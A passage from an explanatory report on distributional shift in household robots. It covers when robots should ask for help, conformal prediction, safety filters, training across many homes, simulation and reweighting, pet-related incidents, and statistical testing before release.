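At 0.5%, the second look usually lowers the risk enough for the robot to go ahead. At 5% it doesn't, so the robot might as well ask immediately. At 50% the look is worthwhile again, because there is a good chance it will resolve the uncertainty, so the robot won't need to ask. If the second picture tends to mislead the model in the same way as the first, looking again is worth less than the table suggests.

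Slowing down reduces the harm a mistake would cause. If a slow, light first touch would only startle a cat, and the robot would notice the cat and withdraw, the harm would be 10 instead of 1,000. The robot could then go ahead without asking whenever the chance of an animal was below 10%.

The rule requires a probability that few robots can provide. The classifier that labeled a cat a rug with 93% confidence had no label for animals, so the other 7% does not measure the chance that the object was an animal. Checking an estimate as low as 0.1% also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 shapes of a certain kind are animals, developers would need to check about 3,000 such shapes and find no animals.

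The burden of a question can also grow with the number the robot has already asked. An owner may not mind the first question of the day, but after the thirtieth may start tapping "yes" without looking, and asking then no longer prevents harm to, for example, a pet cat.

### Asking when several actions stay plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help without needing accurate probabilities. A language model is given the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the options for both bowls may get fairly high scores.

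KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is above a cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Developers collect $N$ example situations and label the right action in each.
2. For each situation, they compute a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores, and take the one in position $\lceil(N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $\hat q$.
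4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$.

Suppose, for example, that $N=99$ and $\epsilon=10\%$, so $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 30%. Now suppose the robot sees a dark shape on the floor, and the model assigns 55% to "wash it", 35% to "leave it alone" and 10% to all other options combined. The robot asks for help because two options meet the 30% threshold.

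If $C(x)$ is the set of options kept in situation $x$, and $y$ is the right action, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[y\in C(x)\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The proof requires only that the example situations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution, which Ren and colleagues assume, are always exchangeable. In the example, the new situation's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, ignoring ties. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot keeps the right action.

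The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong. A poor model gives low confidence to many right actions, which lowers the cutoff, so the robot keeps more options and asks a person for help more often. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the right action is not among the options it kept, so the guarantee also applies to completing the task.

The steps of a chore depend on one another, so Ren and colleagues treat a whole chore as one example and score it by the model's lowest confidence in a right action at any step. Their method, KnowNo, needed 10–24% less human help than other ways of deciding when to ask. *LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by also considering whether each action is feasible.

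### How shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose developers collect their example situations in homes without animals. In a home with a cat, the model gives 95% to "wash it" and 3% to "leave it alone". Only "wash it" passes the cutoff, so the robot washes the cat without asking. If a fifth of the situations in this home involve animals, and the robot always drops the right action in those situations, the chance of keeping the right action falls from 90% to $0.8\times 90\%=72\%$. The method gives the robot no way to detect this drop, because the cutoff depends only on the old examples.

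The guarantee can also fail to protect the cat without a shift, because it holds only on average across all situations. If animals appear in 1% of them, the robot can be wrong about every animal and still be right 90% of the time. Developers could lower $\epsilon$ to 0.1%, in line with the cost rule, but they would then need at least 999 examples. With fewer, the formula in step 3 gives a position past the end of the list of scores, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

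Monitors that use conformal thresholds have the same limits. Sentinel, FAIL-Detect and SAFE can bound the rate of false alarms, but only for successful runs like those used to set the threshold. Agia and colleagues note that their monitor is not guaranteed to catch failures, and that such a guarantee would require data from failed runs. Without a conformal guarantee, the false alarm rate can also exceed its target on new data. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style monitor to give 5% false alarms, it gave 26.5% on held-out data, which included tasks it had not trained on.

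Conformal prediction is still useful for ambiguity that developers expect, such as two bowls on a counter, but it gives little protection against things they don't expect, such as a pet.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each proposed movement against a rule and, if the movement would break the rule, replaces it with the closest movement that wouldn't. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the policy can be as complicated as needed.

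One simple rule is that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches an animal. Let $d$ be the distance to the animal, $m$ a safety margin, $v$ the robot's speed towards it, $t_r$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the braking deceleration. The rule is

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d-m.$$

The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With invented values of 0.2 seconds for the delay, 1 m/s² for the deceleration and 10 cm for the margin, the filter allows about 0.72 m/s at 50 cm from a sleeping cat and about 0.29 m/s at 20 cm. If the cat runs at the robot, braking can't prevent contact, but a stationary arm should do less harm than a moving one.

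The filter needs a value for $d$, the distance to an animal, which the robot can measure only if it detects the animal. A robot that only drives around can avoid this problem by using a depth sensor to keep its distance from everything, without identifying objects. A cleaning robot can't keep its distance from everything because it has to touch the things it washes. If its classifier labels the cat a rug, the filter treats the cat as something the robot may touch and allows the proposed movement.

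Engineers could add checks that don't depend on the classifier. A limit on force would stop the arm from crushing an animal, but it might also prevent the arm from scrubbing a burnt pan, and it wouldn't protect the animal from soap. A heat sensor could detect a warm body whatever label the classifier gave it, but it would also react to towels fresh from the dryer. With the costs used above, it would be worth having the robot ask a few unnecessary questions about warm towels to avoid harming an animal.

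Sinha and colleagues argue that it is practically impossible to prove robots safe in open environments without restrictive assumptions, because nobody can list everything that affects how well the learned parts work. A filter's proof assumes that the distances it receives are correct. Those distances come from the robot's perception system, where distributional shift causes errors.

### The case for caution

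Plaut argues that developers should accept shift as unavoidable and build systems that notice it and respond cautiously. He considers three alternatives, the first of which is to cover every situation in training. He thinks this is impossible in a general environment, partly because the world changes and an agent may meet things that did not exist during its training.

The second is to train an agent that always generalises correctly. His counterexample is a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients, but now finds a vase in the way. Its training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The argument is sound for a robot that knows only what its coffee training taught it, but weaker for a VLA built on a model trained on web data, which probably encodes that people dislike having their vases broken. Even so, the robot can't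 learn from web data whether a particular family regards the crumpled cloth in the corner as rubbish or as the dog's bed.

The third alternative is constant supervision. Plaut objects that there will be too many systems for people to watch, that people react too slowly to check every action, and that a supervising AI could also fail under distributional shift. He therefore wants the agent to ask for supervision when it is uncertain, so that one person can look after many agents.

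A remote operator could fill this role for a household robot. *SAFE* assumes that after an alarm the robot either gives up the task or hands control to a person. How many homes one operator can serve depends on how often the robots ask for help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each robot asks once every five hours of work and each request takes two minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, an operator with 100 working robots is busy two thirds of the time, and a robot waits about 4 minutes for attention. With 125 robots, the wait rises to about 10 minutes. A new software version that made robots ask 25% more often would have the same effect. A shift that affects many homes at once, such as the arrival of Christmas trees, could therefore overwhelm the operators with requests.

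Plaut accepts that asking for help stops working when there are too many agents for each supervisor, but argues that in high-stakes uses, people should deploy only agents they can at least partly supervise. He expects commercial pressure to override this advice, so he studies how agents can act cautiously without outside help.

Plaut's own experiments show how much depends on what happens before help arrives. In the platform game where the agent ran past the moved coin, one of the two best methods asked for help at random moments. It worked because an agent still playing after a long time had probably missed the coin. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because running to the wrong place does no harm in the game. A monitor that waits for a robot to fall behind schedule has the same weakness, since the robot may do harm, such as wetting the cat, before it is late.

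Plaut proposes that the agent deal with slow replies by doing nothing, or following a safe fallback policy, until a person responds. Doing nothing is usually harmless for a robot vacuum cleaner, but may not be for a robot with arms. If a robot freezes while pressing a sponge against a cat, it keeps pressing. One that freezes at the sink may leave the tap running for the ten minutes an operator takes to answer. A two-legged robot falls over if it cuts power to its motors, and it could land on the animal that triggered the alarm.

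The rule that weighs the burden of asking should therefore also weigh the risk of stopping, which changes from moment to moment. Before the robot picks up a pan of hot oil, a pause does almost no harm, so it should ask about the shape on the floor then. Once it is carrying the pan, the better fallback is to put the pan down on the nearest clear surface and wait. But this requires the robot to recognise a clear surface, and even a precautionary movement can go wrong in an unfamiliar room. For example, an arm that pulls back from a cat in front of it may hit another cat behind it.

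## Training for a wider range of homes

A robot that asks for help with unfamiliar things will ask less often if training has made more things familiar. Developers can widen the training distribution $p_0$ by recording in more homes, adding images and text from the web, or generating scenes in a simulator. They can also keep the same data and change how training uses it, for example by giving rare examples more weight.

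### Recording in more homes

π0.5, the policy that several of the tests above used, comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data include about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. For *π0.5* (2025), researchers trained versions of the policy on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They tested each version in mock homes that were not in the training data. The chores were putting dishes in the sink, putting items in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed.

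Each version was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so the 104-location version had no advantage from the quantity of data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

As a control, the researchers trained a version on data from the test homes. The 104-location version did about as well, which suggests that for these chores, data from about 100 other homes can replace data from the customer's own home. But performance was significantly worse when the researchers left out the rest of the training mixture, such as web images and data from other kinds of robot, even for a version trained in the test homes.

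The full policy also did chores in three real homes, with results similar to those in the mock homes. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examines the effect of the number of environments separately from the effect of the number of demonstrations. Researchers used hand-held grippers to record two tasks, pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 environments with 120 demonstrations in each. They trained policies on subsets of these recordings and tested them in 8 new environments. Policies trained on more environments performed better even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Using all the demonstrations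 from each environment instead of half made almost no difference.

The improvement roughly followed a power law. If a robot's failure rate follows one, each doubling of the number of training homes cuts it by the same proportion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot trained in 10 homes fails 40% of the time, and each doubling cuts the failure rate by a quarter. The robot would need about 1,500 homes to reach a failure rate of 5%, and about 72,000 to reach 1%.

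More variety does not always help. Wilcox and colleagues doubled their simulated training set by adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 new tasks, while keeping the number of training steps the same. π0.5's performance did not change significantly on any of their five sets of tests. Its success rate with kinds of objects absent from training went from 26.4% to 23.0%. The new tasks may have added little useful variety because they used the same actions with different objects, and every demonstration in the original set already had its own arrangement of objects.

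In *π0.7*, which describes a successor to π0.5, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) found that variety did matter. They trained one version without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the varied fifth did significantly worse on short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected data.

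Recording widely also brings in clumsy demonstrations. When Ai and colleagues trained on more of their laundry recordings, including the slow and untidy ones, the policy could get worse. Once they labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, performance kept improving as they added data, and they could ask the finished policy for fast, high-quality work.

The full π0.7 policy often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues point out that with so much training data it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

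### Learning from videos of people

Collecting training data with robots is expensive and slow, so some companies record people doing chores instead. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, announced a policy called Helix 2.5. Figure trained the policy first on Index, its own collection of videos of human behaviour, and then on data for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the company tested it in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that had supplied no training data.

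Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules for Figure's tests in homes. The robot had to finish the whole chore, such as putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket with at most a minute per toy. A run counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the policy in all the homes. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot.

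The policy completed 237 of 420 runs (56%), Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. A version with the same design and chore data, but without the videos, completed about 9% (8.3% in Levi's account).

This is a strict way to score a long chore. If a robot puts each toy away correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish a set of 14 in only about 56% of runs. But a run in which the robot missed one toy also gets the same score as a run in which a person had to stop it from hurting somebody, and owners would care a great deal about the difference.

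The comparison shows that the videos helped, but not that they are better than web data. The weaker version started with random weights, whereas many robot policies start from a model trained on images and text. Figure ran the test itself, and Gulf News notes that the results had not yet been independently peer-reviewed.

### Labour and privacy

Collecting the data for a single task can take little labour. In the data-scaling experiments, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train two policies, one that folds towels and one that unplugs chargers. Both policies succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. But each policy does only one of the many tasks in a household.

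Collecting the Index videos takes far more labour. Levi reports Figure's claim that more than 86,000 people contribute each week through a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That comes to roughly 350,000 hours a week, or about four hours per person. At that rate, it takes under 12 minutes to add 400 hours of video, which is the amount of mobile-robot data used to train π0.5.

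Such video can also expose private details of the home where it is recorded. A wearable camera can capture medicine on a shelf, a letter on the table, or a guest who never agreed to take part, and the contributor can consent only for themselves. If the videos are later labeled by hand, strangers will see these details too.

Privacy concerns can also skew the data. People with small children or very untidy homes may be less willing to let a company record them, in which case the data would contain too few of the conditions that make chores difficult.

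Companies may keep collecting training data after they sell a robot. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X whose owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. The article advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings. A robot that calls for help when something unusual happens would send out pictures of those moments. Those pictures would be valuable training data, but the family might rather keep them private.

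### What a robot gains from the web

A VLA usually starts from a model that has learned from the web what thousands of things look like. A photograph captioned "folding a towel" may help the robot recognise a towel, but it doesn't contain the joint angles and grip the robot needs to fold one.

Physical Intelligence's summary of its study, *π0.5* (2025), gives figures for versions of π0.5 trained without some of the data. The robot had to move named objects into a drawer. The table shows how often it chose the right object and how often it put that object in the right place.

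| Training data | Familiar kinds: right object | Familiar kinds: success | New kinds: right object | New kinds: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without robot data from laboratories | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Removing the web data from training hardly changed performance on familiar kinds of object, but lowered it by 20 points on new kinds, mostly because the robot chose the wrong object. Removing it made no significant difference to performance on full chores in the mock homes, although those tests had only ten trials per chore.

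Removing the data from robots in other homes lowered performance even more. With new kinds of object, the robot chose correctly only a third of the time, even though its training still included the web data. Part of the drop may come from having less robot data overall. This result also suggests that web knowledge is of limited use to a robot until it has enough robot data to connect names with movements.

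Robot training can also damage what a model learned from the web. In the two-armed tests by Wilcox and colleagues, GR00T N1.6 handled kinds of objects absent from training better than the other trained policies did. Of the tasks it completed, 55.6% were the ones requested, compared with 35.1% for the next best policy. Its developers had frozen its image-and-text model so robot training could not alter it, which Wilcox and colleagues suspect helped.

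Movement carries over less reliably. GPT-6.1-Sol, which had no training on these robot demonstrations, succeeded at 64.1% of the familiar tasks that involved picking something up and putting it down. It succeeded at only 26.5% when it had to pass an object from one hand to the other, and 13.1% with things like doors and drawers. Similarly, the trained policies could often pick things up with the arm they hadn't used for that task in training, but did much worse at opening things with it.

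Training on other robots doesn't always help either. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a policy of the same design that started from the same kind of image-and-text model but had no earlier robot training. With one arm, π0 averaged 31.7% and the other policy 22.8%, but with two arms π0 averaged 29.6% and the other policy 30.4%.

In one encouraging exception, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts on a large two-armed robot for which they had no laundry data. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with that robot.

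They also used pictures to pass web knowledge to the policy. A separate model, trained on web images and videos, generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy acts to reach that state. The robot data included moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but never the reverse. When the researchers asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the pictures were critical to success.

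### Simulated homes

Simulation needs no access to anyone's home. A common method is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulated scenes so widely that, they hope, a real home will look like one more variation. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, contrasts this with domain adaptation, which uses data from the place where the robot will work. For a household task, randomisation might go as follows:

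1. Developers list what will vary, such as the brightness of the lamps, the texture of the floor and the position of the furniture, and choose a range for each.
2. The software picks a random value for each and builds the scene.
3. A program produces a demonstration of the task in that scene, and the developers keep it if the task succeeds.
4. They repeat this thousands of times and train a policy on the results.
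5. They test the policy in scenes it hasn't seen, and finally on a real robot.

The demonstrations in step 3 can come from a few human recordings. Wilcox and colleagues cut recordings into parts, such as grasping an apple or putting something on a plate. They then fitted the parts to objects in new positions and joined them into new tasks, which gave them 7,000 one-armed demonstrations of 70 tasks. The earlier software they built on could make the robot move in odd sweeps or hit itself when an object had moved far from its original place.

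*RoboCasa365* (2026) shows how much the variety of training scenes can matter. Its simulated kitchens combine 50 layouts with 50 styles to make 2,500 scenes. Researchers trained policies on 5, 25 or all 2,500 scenes, then tested the policies in ten other kitchens.

| Kitchens in training | Success in new kitchens | Success after further training on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.6% | 53.3% |
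| 25 | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| 2,500 | 44.7% | 62.4% |

Going from 5 kitchens to 25 added 10 points, but going from 25 to 2,500 added only about 5. The 2,500 kitchens are also less varied than they may seem, because each layout appears 50 times in different styles.

The drawback of randomisation is that it covers only what the developers decided to vary. Let $\theta$ stand for all the settings in step 1. The simulator's training distribution is

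$$p_0(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

If no setting of $\theta$ puts a cat in the scene, the simulator will never produce an image of a cat, no matter how many scenes it generates.

Developers who think of cats can add them to a simulation, but they must also decide how the cats behave. A simulated cat that lies still would teach the robot little about one that walks under its arm or runs from a sponge. Paudel notes that no simulation models the real world perfectly, so a policy may still do worse on a real robot than in the simulator.

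### Giving rare examples more weight

Sometimes developers have examples of everything the robot will meet, but in the wrong proportions. They can correct this by weighting the examples. The risk in the new home is an average over $p^*$, and multiplying and dividing by $p_0$ turns it into an average over the training distribution:

$$R_{p^*}(f)=\int p^*(x,y)\,\ell\,dx\,dy=\int p_0(x,y)\,\frac{p^*(x,y)}{p_0(x,y)}\,\ell\,dx\,dy.$$

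Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and the integral becomes a sum over labels. Each training example therefore gets the weight $p^*(x,y)/p_0(x,y)$. The weight simplifies to $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ under covariate shift and to $p^*(y)/p_0(y)$ under label shift.

Suppose animals make up 1% of the training data and 20% of what the robot encounters in use, but look the same in both. Each animal example gets a weight of $0.20/0.01=20$, and each object example gets $0.80/0.99\approx0.81$. If the training data contains no animals, their weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

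Large weights also make the result less reliable, because it then depends on a few pictures. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 10,000 images, 100 of which show animals, the effective sample size is about 2,150. If only one image shows an animal, it gets a weight of 2,000 and the effective sample size falls to about 25. If that image is blurred or badly labelled, it could spoil the estimate.

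Developers seldom know $p^*(x)$, but they can estimate the ratio without labels by training a second classifier to distinguish images of the new home from an equal number of training images. If this classifier gives an image a probability $c$ of coming from the new home, the weight is $c/(1-c)$, so a probability of about 95% corresponds to a weight of 20. But if the classifier recognises the new home by its wallpaper, it gives nearly every training image a weight close to zero, including useful pictures of cats.

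Weighting may also have little effect on a large network. Once the network has memorised its few pictures of animals, the loss on them is close to zero, so multiplying it by 20 hardly changes the training.

### Training for the worst group

Developers who don't know how common animals will be can avoid guessing. They divide the training data into groups, such as objects and animals, and train the model to reduce the highest error rate among them:

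$$\min_f\max_g R_g(f).$$

In an example with invented numbers, the earlier classifier errs on 2% of objects and 60% of animals, while a second errs on 5% of objects and 10% of animals. If 1% of the training data are animals, their average error rates are about 2.6% and 5.1%, so ordinary training selects the first, while worst-group training selects the second. In a home where animals make up 20% of the images, the first has an error rate of 13.6% and the second 6%.

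This method guarantees that the error rate in any home is no higher than the worst group's, whatever the mixture of groups, because the home's error rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates. The guarantee assumes that each group looks the same in the new home as it did in training, and that developers measured its error on enough images that weren't used for training. It also covers only groups that someone defined and collected. If the "animals" group contains only cats and dogs, its low error rate may not hold for tortoises.

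### Adapting to one home

Once a robot is in a new home, it can collect as many unlabelled images there as it needs. Domain adaptation uses these images during training. One approach is to learn features that are similar in the old and new homes. Developers can train a second network to predict from the features which home an image came from, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. If the new home differs only in its yellowish lamps, the features should then stop depending on the colour of the light.

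This can go wrong if the training homes had no animals and the new home has many. The features can then match only if the cats' features resemble those of something in the old homes, such as rugs. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, the distance between the homes would shrink, but $\lambda$, the total error of the best joint model, would rise. If cats and rugs have the same features, no classifier using those features can separate them, so the robot can't wash the rugs and leave the cats alone.

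A more limited method estimates only how common each kind of thing is. In the earlier example of label shift, a certain blurred view arises from 60% of animals and 10% of rugs. If animals make up a share $\pi$ of the dark shapes on the floor, the share of shapes with that view is

$$s=0.6\pi+0.1(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{s-0.1}{0.5}.$$

If 20% of the shapes have the blurred view, the robot can calculate that 20% of them are animals without needing any labels. It can then correct its probabilities for this home. But the calculation assumes that rugs look the same as they did in training. If poor evening light blurs 20% of rugs, the robot would get the same answer in a home with no animals.

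Correcting for a known kind of change can work well. Seol and colleagues did this by shifting CLIP's image embeddings to suit a new setting. The adjustment moves all the embeddings as a group, so it doesn't depend on the model's guesses being right.

Letting a robot learn from its own answers is riskier. In self-training, the robot treats its confident answers as correct labels and trains on them. If the robot kept every answer with a confidence above 90%, the classifier that labelled a sleeping cat "rug" with 93% confidence would add the cat to its examples of rugs. If training then raised the score for "rug" from 6 to 7 and left the other scores unchanged, its confidence in the wrong label would rise to 97%.

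The robot could also become unable to detect the mistake. A detector that compares new images with stored examples would now find a close match for the cat and stop raising an alarm. After a week in the home, the robot could be less accurate than on the day it arrived, yet more confident in its predictions.

To avoid this, the robot needs evidence that doesn't come from its own classifier. An owner could correct it, or a person could label the situations it gets into, as in DAgger. The robot could also detect that something it classified as a rug has moved on its own.

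Paudel describes another option, which is to give the robot several fixed models, each suited to one kind of environment, and have it try them to find which works best. The robot can't teach itself anything new this way, but its makers can test every model beforehand. The trials still carry a risk, since the robot may discover that a model is wrong only by using it on a real cat.

### Common pets and rare ones

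The most useful remedy for failures around cats and dogs is probably to collect demonstrations in homes that have them. A VLA trained on web data already recognises these animals, but Bae and colleagues found in tests that a robot can recognise an animal and still move carelessly near it. The training data lacks examples of a robot stopping its wiping when a cat lies down in front of it, or cleaning around a sleeping dog. A person can record these by controlling the robot remotely, so no untrained policy has to work near an animal. If only a few of the recordings include pets, weighting or worst-group training can give those recordings more influence.

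More homes help less with rare things. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 unusual things, such as a pet tortoise or an oxygen machine, and each appears independently in 1 home in 500. The chance that a collection from 104 homes misses a particular one is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{104}\approx 81\%.$$

The collection would miss about 810 of the 1,000 unusual things. A customer's home contains two of the 1,000 on average, and 1.6 of those would be absent from the training data. Recordings from 1,500 homes would reduce the average number absent to 0.1, but about 1 home in 10 would still contain something the robot had never seen. If the company sold 100,000 robots, that would be nearly 10,000 homes.

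## Testing before release and monitoring in use

No matter how many homes a manufacturer records training data in, some customers' homes will contain things missing from that data. The manufacturer therefore needs to estimate how often the robot will do harm before releasing it, then monitor it in use to find out if the estimate was wrong. Simpler household machines have had accidents with animals for years, although distributional shift doesn't explain the best-known accidents.

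### Hedgehogs

Robotic lawn mowers sometimes run into hedgehogs. In trials with dead hedgehogs, Rasmussen and colleagues found that the mowers almost always had to touch the animal to detect it. Some models injured it and others didn't. The team then designed a standard safety test for mowers.

A mower that finds obstacles by bumping into them has no trained model that could fail on unfamiliar data. Instead, it lacks a suitable sensor, or a guard that keeps the blades off small animals. Its maker may not discover this problem without testing the mower on something the size of a hedgehog.

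A dead hedgehog is a reasonable substitute for a live one when testing what the blades do, but it is cold and doesn't move. A mower that detected animals by their heat might fail the test and still avoid live hedgehogs.

### Robot vacuums and pet waste

Reviewed's *These two robot vacs claim to avoid dog poop* describes videos of vacuums that drove through dog waste and tracked it all over the floor. According to Apartment Therapy's *Good News*, iRobot, which makes the Roomba, first tried to solve this with pressure and smell sensors. When those didn't work, the company trained an image recogniser on photographs of real waste and of Play-Doh models. Employees contributed photographs of their own pets' waste, taken from different angles.

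iRobot's chief executive put the number of Play-Doh models at "many, many thousands", as Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reports. Futurism's *Poop Patrol*, quoting Ars Technica, gives the size of the training set as hundreds of thousands of images, some of them simulated. The result was the Roomba j7+, which came out in 2021.

A review site compared the j7 with a cheaper Roomba in *iRobot Roomba j7+ vs Roomba i1*.

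| | Roomba j7 | Roomba i1 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensing | Camera | Light-based |
| Object recognition | Yes | No |
| Obstacles avoided, bare floor | 93% | 0% |
| Obstacles avoided, carpet | 58% | 0% |
| Always avoided pet waste | Yes | No |

The i1 has no object recognition, so its failures, like the mower's, are not cases of distributional shift. The j7 has a trained model, and it avoided far fewer obstacles on carpet than on bare floor. Shift could be part of the reason, for example if iRobot's photographs showed mostly bare floors. Obstacles may also be harder to see against carpet. The two percentages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

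Training on imitation waste made of Play-Doh could itself cause a distributional shift, because the network might learn to recognise the material's colour or sheen. iRobot could check for this only by testing the vacuum on real waste left out of the training data.

The j7+ also sends its owner photographs of unfamiliar obstacles, and the owner can tell it to carry on or go around them. According to The Robot Report, iRobot uses these answers to train each owner's robot. The company promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid pet waste. This probably brought in useful reports of failures, because owners could get a new vacuum by reporting one.

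### Humanoids in homes

Home humanoids are much newer. According to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product liability lawyer, Figure began testing its third humanoid in homes in late 2025. Around the same time, Unitree started shipping its R1 for $4,900 and 1X began selling NEO.

There seems to be no well-documented case so far of a home humanoid harming an animal. In one of the more alarming incidents of 2026, a humanoid at a conference in Beijing lost its remote connection during a demonstration and fell on its back. According to Mint's *All alone with a robot*, it kept jerking until staff pinned it down and switched it off. Training in a wider range of homes would not have prevented this, because the immediate cause was the lost connection.

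The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety because few of these robots are in homes yet and people do some of their work. According to the lawyer's article, NEO is about 60–70% autonomous, and a remote operator in a headset does the rest. If the operator takes over whenever a cat walks in, NEO's record with cats mostly reflects the operator's skill.

### Operating limits

Operating limits are a manufacturer's written statement of the rooms, lighting, people and animals for which it has approved a robot. They turn the operational design domain, discussed earlier, into checkable conditions. The limits below are invented examples.

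| Condition | Approved | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Kitchens and living rooms without open stairs | Stay out |
| Light | At least 50 lux at floor level | Turn on a lamp or wait |
| People | Nobody within 50 cm of a moving arm | Stop the arm |
| Animals | Cats and dogs, at least 1 metre from the sponge | Put the sponge down and wait |

A limit protects people only if the robot or its owner can tell when conditions fall outside it. The light limit is easy to enforce because a cheap sensor can measure brightness directly. The animal limit is much harder to enforce because the robot has to notice a ferret and recognise that it is neither a cat nor a dog, and distributional shift can impair that ability. The manufacturer could instead have the owner list the household's animals during setup, but the list will be wrong once the family gets another pet.

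In Europe, a manufacturer may not be able to avoid the problem by approving the robot only for homes without animals. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to determine a machine's limits, including any "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It defines this as use that goes against the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", which probably includes using a cleaning robot in a home with a cat.

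### The rule of three

Once the limits are set, the manufacturer can test the robot within them. Suppose the robot harms an animal in a fraction $p$ of encounters, and that encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters in a row without harm is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest harm rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

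If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is probably below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, one robot working day and night would need about 104 days to finish them.

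If the robot does fail during the test, the manufacturer needs more trials to support the same claim.

| Failures seen | Highest plausible rate | Trials for a rate below 1% | Trials for a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |

If developers repair the robot after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested different software.

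Even a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters may be too high. If 10,000 robots each met a pet ten times a day, they would harm about ten pets a day at that rate.

The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a manufacturer runs 300 trials without a failure, 30 in each of ten homes, but the robot either always recognises a particular family's cat or never does. The 30 trials in each home then provide no more evidence than one, so the manufacturer effectively has ten trials, and the robot could still fail in up to 26% of homes.

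An overall figure can also hide a high failure rate for a kind of animal that was rarely tested. If 297 of the 300 trials used dogs and three used cats, the cat results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

### Conditions outside the test

Both the 1% and the 1 in 10,000 apply only to the conditions tested. Let $q$ be the share of real encounters that fall outside those conditions, and assume the worst, that the robot fails in all of them. The highest plausible failure rate $R$ in use is then

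$$R\approx(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n}+q.$$

If 2% of encounters fall outside the tested conditions, 300 trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. With 30,000 such trials, the limit is still about 2%, because more trials reduce only the uncertainty about the tested conditions. The manufacturer would do better to spend its money on testing new conditions or on making the robot stop safely when it meets them.

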